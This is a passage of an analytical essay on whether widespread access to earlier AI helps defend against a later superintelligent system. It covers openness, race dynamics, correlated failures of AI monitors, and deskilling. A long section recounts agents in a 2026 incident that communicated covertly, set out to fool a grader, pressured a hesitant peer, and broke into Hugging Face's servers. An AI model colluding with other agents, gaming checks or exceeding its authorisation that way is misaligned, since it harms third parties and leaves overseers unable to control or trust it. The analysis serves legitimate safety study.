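The formula in the first section includes only catastrophes, but an attack that kills fifty people is terrible in itself and may also change how ready society is for the later system. It could frighten people into building defences, but a large enough disaster could instead leave society poorer, divided and short of the people who would have built those defences.

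Computer security is the clearest example of learning. The Morris worm disrupted a sizeable part of the early internet in November 1988, and within weeks the American government had funded a centre to coordinate responses to such incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how later worms and attacks, some of them by fifteen-year-olds, led companies to pay people for reporting flaws, test their programs automatically and distribute fixes faster. The learning was slow and incomplete, since WannaCry still disrupted British hospitals nearly thirty years after the Morris worm.

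In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. In response to this small attack, the government spent billions of dollars on vaccines, detectors and research. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, although some experts still dispute this. Some of the new protection also brought new risks, because the money greatly increased the number of people who worked with dangerous germs.

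The COVID-19 pandemic had both kinds of effect on a far larger scale. Companies produced effective vaccines in less than a year, using methods that will help against the next disease. Meanwhile, the share of the world's children who received three doses of the basic vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough fell from 86% in 2019 to 81% in 2021. The World Health Organization and UNICEF called it the largest sustained decline in childhood vaccination in about thirty years. Disrupted clinics and misinformation each caused much of this. If an attack came during such a period, fewer people would be protected and more would distrust official advice.

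Society seems to learn most easily from harm that is visible, that victims recover from, and that somebody already knows how to remedy. A computer worm usually meets these conditions, unlike a pandemic. The typical incident is also a poor guide to the overall effect. If society learns enough from each of nine small incidents to cut the danger from the later system by one percentage point, but one disaster adds ten, it ends up less safe than it started.

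A scare in one field can sometimes prompt protection in another before anyone has died there. The Irish Times reports that worries about biology grew after Anthropic's Mythos model showed what it could do in hacking and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The newspaper says the leading companies are now working more on biological tests and safeguards. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* described a new AI Biosecurity Lab in Britain, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to speed up work on medicines and vaccines while making sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

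## Whether the earlier AI would hasten or help the later system

OpenAI and Anthropic can promise money to a biosecurity laboratory because so many people pay to use their AI, but those customers also help pay for the next, more capable model. The fifth premise is that wide access speeds preparation at least as much as it hastens the later system. In the earlier example, where people are ready in month 18 and the later system is due in month 24, wide access could safely hasten the system by up to six months, but if it arrived in month 16, nobody would be ready. The sixth premise concerns whether the earlier AI will help people or the later system once that system arrives.

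### What openness does to the pace of research

Scott Alexander had complained that openness lets the most careless developer set the pace. Bostrom examined the question much more fully in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He defines openness as publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. That differs from wide access, because hundreds of millions of people can use a company's AI without learning how the company made it. Releasing a model's weights falls somewhere between the two, since the developer gives away the finished model but doesn't necessarily disclose how it was trained.

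Publishing existing work immediately speeds its spread, because one person's use of an algorithm doesn't limit anyone else's. Bostrom expected this effect to be small because so much AI research was already public.

The effect on new research is harder to predict. If a law or custom forced all developers to publish, they would earn less from new ideas and might invest less in finding them. They would still have some reasons to invest. A company that does its own research finds it easier to follow other people's. Copying also takes time, so whoever has an idea first gets a short lead. And if a mining company invents a way to reach buried ore, it profits from using the method in its own mine even if rivals copy it. Openness would also stop researchers from repeating each other's work and spare them negotiations over patents.

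Bostrom was unsure which effects would be stronger. He thought a single laboratory publishing more than its rivals would probably speed up the field, but he cited an economic model in which even a philanthropist who gives ideas away can slow growth by driving out commercial research. Open weights could have a similar effect. A free AI model that does nearly as well as a paid one takes customers from the frontier company, which may then have less to spend on its next model. Or the company may work faster to stay ahead of the free competition.

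Whether faster progress is bad depends partly on how much weight one gives future generations. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives, delay harms those alive now. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about whether humanity survives. Faster progress then looks harmful because it leaves less time for safety research. Extra openness would also benefit safety research less than other AI research, since safety researchers are likely to share their work anyway. But faster progress could help if a well-behaved superintelligence arrived in time to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Bostrom gives these considerations fairly little weight because he expects slightly more openness to change the pace only modestly.

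### A closer race

He worries much more about how close the race will be at the end. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose a team has a working superintelligence but needs six more months to build and test a way to control it. With a year's lead, the team could wait and still be ahead, but with a two-week lead it would fall behind unless its rivals also stopped. A team with a small lead could also lose it by adopting a safety measure that made its AI a hundred times slower.

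The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safety work. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three rivals and 64% with twenty.

Openness also affects who is likely to win. A large company or national project has an enormous advantage if every team has to make all the discoveries itself, but if the ideas are public and only one insight is missing, a small group with enough computing power might supply it. Reaching the frontier costs more every year, so for now a lone inventor looks unlikely to win.

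Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. Outsiders may help more with safety than with performance, because a team soon finds out if it has overrated its AI's abilities but can go on overrating its safety until something goes wrong. Openness makes it less likely that one small group will keep all the benefits of AI. It gives society more warning, but this warning comes from knowing what AI can do and what developers plan, and a company can reveal both without publishing its code. A public service gives much of the same warning by letting people see for themselves what the AI can do.

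The drawbacks of openness are smaller early on, because ideas that a laboratory publishes long before superintelligence would have spread by then anyway. A laboratory could start open and close later, as Sutskever proposed for OpenAI. But if a laboratory is free to close, others have little reason to believe its promise to share what it eventually builds, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness.

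Benjamin Hoffman thought founding OpenAI was itself a mistake. In his 2017 essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he argued that DeepMind had a comfortable lead and could have taken its time over anything that looked dangerous. OpenAI became a close competitor and, by publishing its results, helped other developers, who might care less about safety, to compete too. A team that trusts itself more than it trusts its rivals may then skip some safety checks to finish first, and the rivals may notice and do the same.

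Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he wrote, sharing the research would be a public good, but OpenAI would still draw money, talent and attention away from people trying to work out how to align a superintelligence. He noted that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder, had just made its biggest grant to date to OpenAI, in return for a seat on the board.

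The possibility he thought less likely now looks more relevant. OpenAI went on to build some of the systems that worry people most, and several companies are within months of each other. But Google might well have faced other rivals if OpenAI had never existed. Hoffman's argument is also about founding laboratories and publishing their research, so it gives little reason to oppose letting a hospital use the finished product.

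### Money, shared research and AI that improves AI

Wide access could hasten the later system by earning money for developers, spreading their research, or putting AI to work on AI research. The money is now substantial. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July. Some of this revenue pays for chips and researchers, and investors also contribute more because the market is growing.

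As a rough illustration, if the computing power behind the leading models grew fourfold each year (an invented rate), a developer with half the budget would reach any given level six months later, and one with 10% less about a month later. If revenue also determines how quickly spending grows, the delay lengthens every year. Losing half their income could therefore delay developers by as much as the whole margin in the example of month 24. But hospitals, schools and water companies probably provide only a small part of that income, so giving them access would achieve much of the preparation while speeding up development only a little. Google and Meta can also pay for research from their advertising revenue regardless.

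Shared research mostly helps developers who are behind. Open weights let them start from a good model, and even when a company publishes nothing, its rivals can train models on the answers its service gives. The leader learns much less from this. So sharing probably affects how many developers could build the later system more than how soon it arrives. Having more developers able to build it makes it harder for any of them to pause. A monitored service avoids much of this problem because the company keeps its weights and methods to itself.

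AI that does AI research could matter most, because each improvement can speed up the next. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the percentages were based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

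Even a large contribution from AI speeds research up only modestly while people do the rest. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would go twice as fast, and at 90% ten times, so most of the acceleration would come late. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a company with one AI as good as the best human AI researchers could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it without a break. He thinks the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might then take only months.

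He adds that all those copies might work inside a single company, which suggests a reply to the worry about timing. A laboratory can use its newest model before anyone outside does, even if it has no customers. It might even have more chips for research if it didn't have to serve hundreds of millions of people. Restricting public access would therefore do little to slow this kind of progress, and restricting what laboratories do internally could slow it far more. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI delayed training its frontier models, a delay that limiting access for hospitals or schools would not have caused.

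The reply is less convincing about money, because somebody has to pay for the chips. It also raises a problem for supporters of wide access. If laboratories use their best models privately for months, defenders are further behind than a comparison of public models suggests. Still, selling moderately capable AI through a monitored service probably speeds preparation by more than it hastens the later system, unless that system is already close. This is less clear for publishing frontier research or the weights of the best models.

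### Whose side the earlier AI is on

Even if wide access to earlier AI does not bring the later system sooner, the earlier AI could still fail as a defence. The models might share a flaw, the stronger system might take them over, they might cooperate against their users, or people might forget how to manage without them.

Altman hoped in 2015 that good people's AIs would keep the few bad actors in check. Bengio objects that an AI may behave badly even if its owner means well.

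Bostrom notes that AIs built from the same template, or slight variations on it, may all have the same flaw in how people control them. Openness could make this more likely, because laboratories would borrow each other's code instead of writing their own. Some evidence suggests that models from different companies are already alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. The most accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

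The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get independent protection by buying from two suppliers, although a badly written question can mislead every model, and a mistake in a test is very different from a failure to notice an attack. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both. A capable attacker would also look for the attacks that both miss.

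The later system might also try to take over the defenders' AI. It could steal the passwords that control an AI, alter an open model before a hospital installs it, or, without breaking into anything, hide instructions in the emails that the AI reads. OpenAI's agents were vulnerable to something similar in July 2026, because they did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. One agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, reasoned that it shouldn't, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and imposed a six-minute deadline. If AIs of similar ability can put this kind of pressure on each other, a much more persuasive one would presumably be more effective.

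### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is also the best evidence so far of AI systems cooperating when nobody wanted them to. The systems were agents, which are running copies of a model that each use a computer to work on a task. In May and June, OpenAI was training research models it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave each other notes on a shared internal service and to reach the internet.

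One of OpenAI's teams saw signs of this in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who responded did not realize how much the agents had been communicating. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes, and allowed testing to resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs.

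On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task couldn't be done posted a request for help that other agents could see. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

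The agents soon had a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the answers. They set out to fool it, and some looked for clues at Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

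About 700 agents joined the attack. Of 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to help the group's cheating and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Roughly 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but probably not all of them refused. Nearly all the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part, so many of the 500 had probably finished already or had not yet arrived. At least one agent did refuse, describing another agent's uploads as malicious, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

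Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July, after most of them had stopped running for reasons METR couldn't establish, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents went back to attacking OpenAI and eventually gained full control of one of its research clusters. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

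This is a poor record for earlier AI as a protector. The agents were supposed to work separately, but within hours they were pursuing a common aim that nobody had given them. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to volunteer. OpenAI found that a training run behind its internal model had reinforced elaborate kinds of cheating. It expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

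The agents were trying to fool an automatic grader, however, not plotting against humanity, and they often got in each other's way. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in his summary that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards for the test, and it claims in its technical report (2026) that the protections on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

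The attack also gives some support to the argument for wide access. Hugging Face monitored its own systems, and when American models refused to help it investigate, it could use an open-weight Chinese model instead. If it had relied on OpenAI to notice the attack, the agents might have had six more days inside its systems.

### Whether AIs with different owners would combine

Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model doing similar work for one company. Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. METR noticed that agents could understand extremely terse messages, perhaps because the same or similar AIs had written them. A bank's AI and a hospital's AI may have different makers, and they will have different instructions and information, so they would have much less in common than the attackers did and less reason to combine.

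The AIs would also have trouble trusting each other. A bank's AI can't inspect a hospital's AI to see whether it will keep a promise, but each owner can inspect its own system and set other AIs to watch it. If AIs find a way to communicate secretly, an overseer might find it too and join in by pretending to be one of them. OpenAI's agents had this weakness, because anyone with access to their board could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. An overseer has to be looking to find such messages, though. These were on OpenAI's own system, and the company still took eleven days to find out what the agents were doing.

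AIs may also help each other when they gain nothing from it. OpenAI's agents helped each other even though this hurt their work on their own tasks. The company believes that their unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents worked together, and other developers also train agents this way. If such training teaches agents a general habit of helping any AI that asks, they may help other companies' systems too.

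Bostrom considers a hopeful scenario in which many AIs with different goals compete for human customers, as companies do, and none can seize control alone or with allies. He questions how long this would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law on them. He also offers a less attractive comparison with seventeenth-century Europe, in which the AIs are the great powers and human populations are small principalities hoping to join the winning side. AIs could also compete fiercely without benefiting people. Bostrom observes that competition among early Homo sapiens did little for the other human species alive at the time.

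AIs may do harm together without intending to cooperate. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices sharply down and then back up in about half an hour. Having different owners doesn't protect against this kind of accident, because each program may be doing just what its owner wants.

### Managing without it

A hospital can survive a flawed or disloyal AI if its staff can switch it off and carry on working, but long use may make them less able to. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one growth that could turn into cancer in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% a few months after. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have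 changed, so AI might not explain the whole drop.

Wide access probably makes people more skilled at working with AI. But the technician may be able to tell good advice from bad because she used to do the job herself, and her successor may never have done it. The hospital can preserve some of that ability by turning its AI off for a day every few months and running on staff, paper and telephones. These drills are expensive and disruptive, and managers will be tempted to stop them after several years without an emergency.
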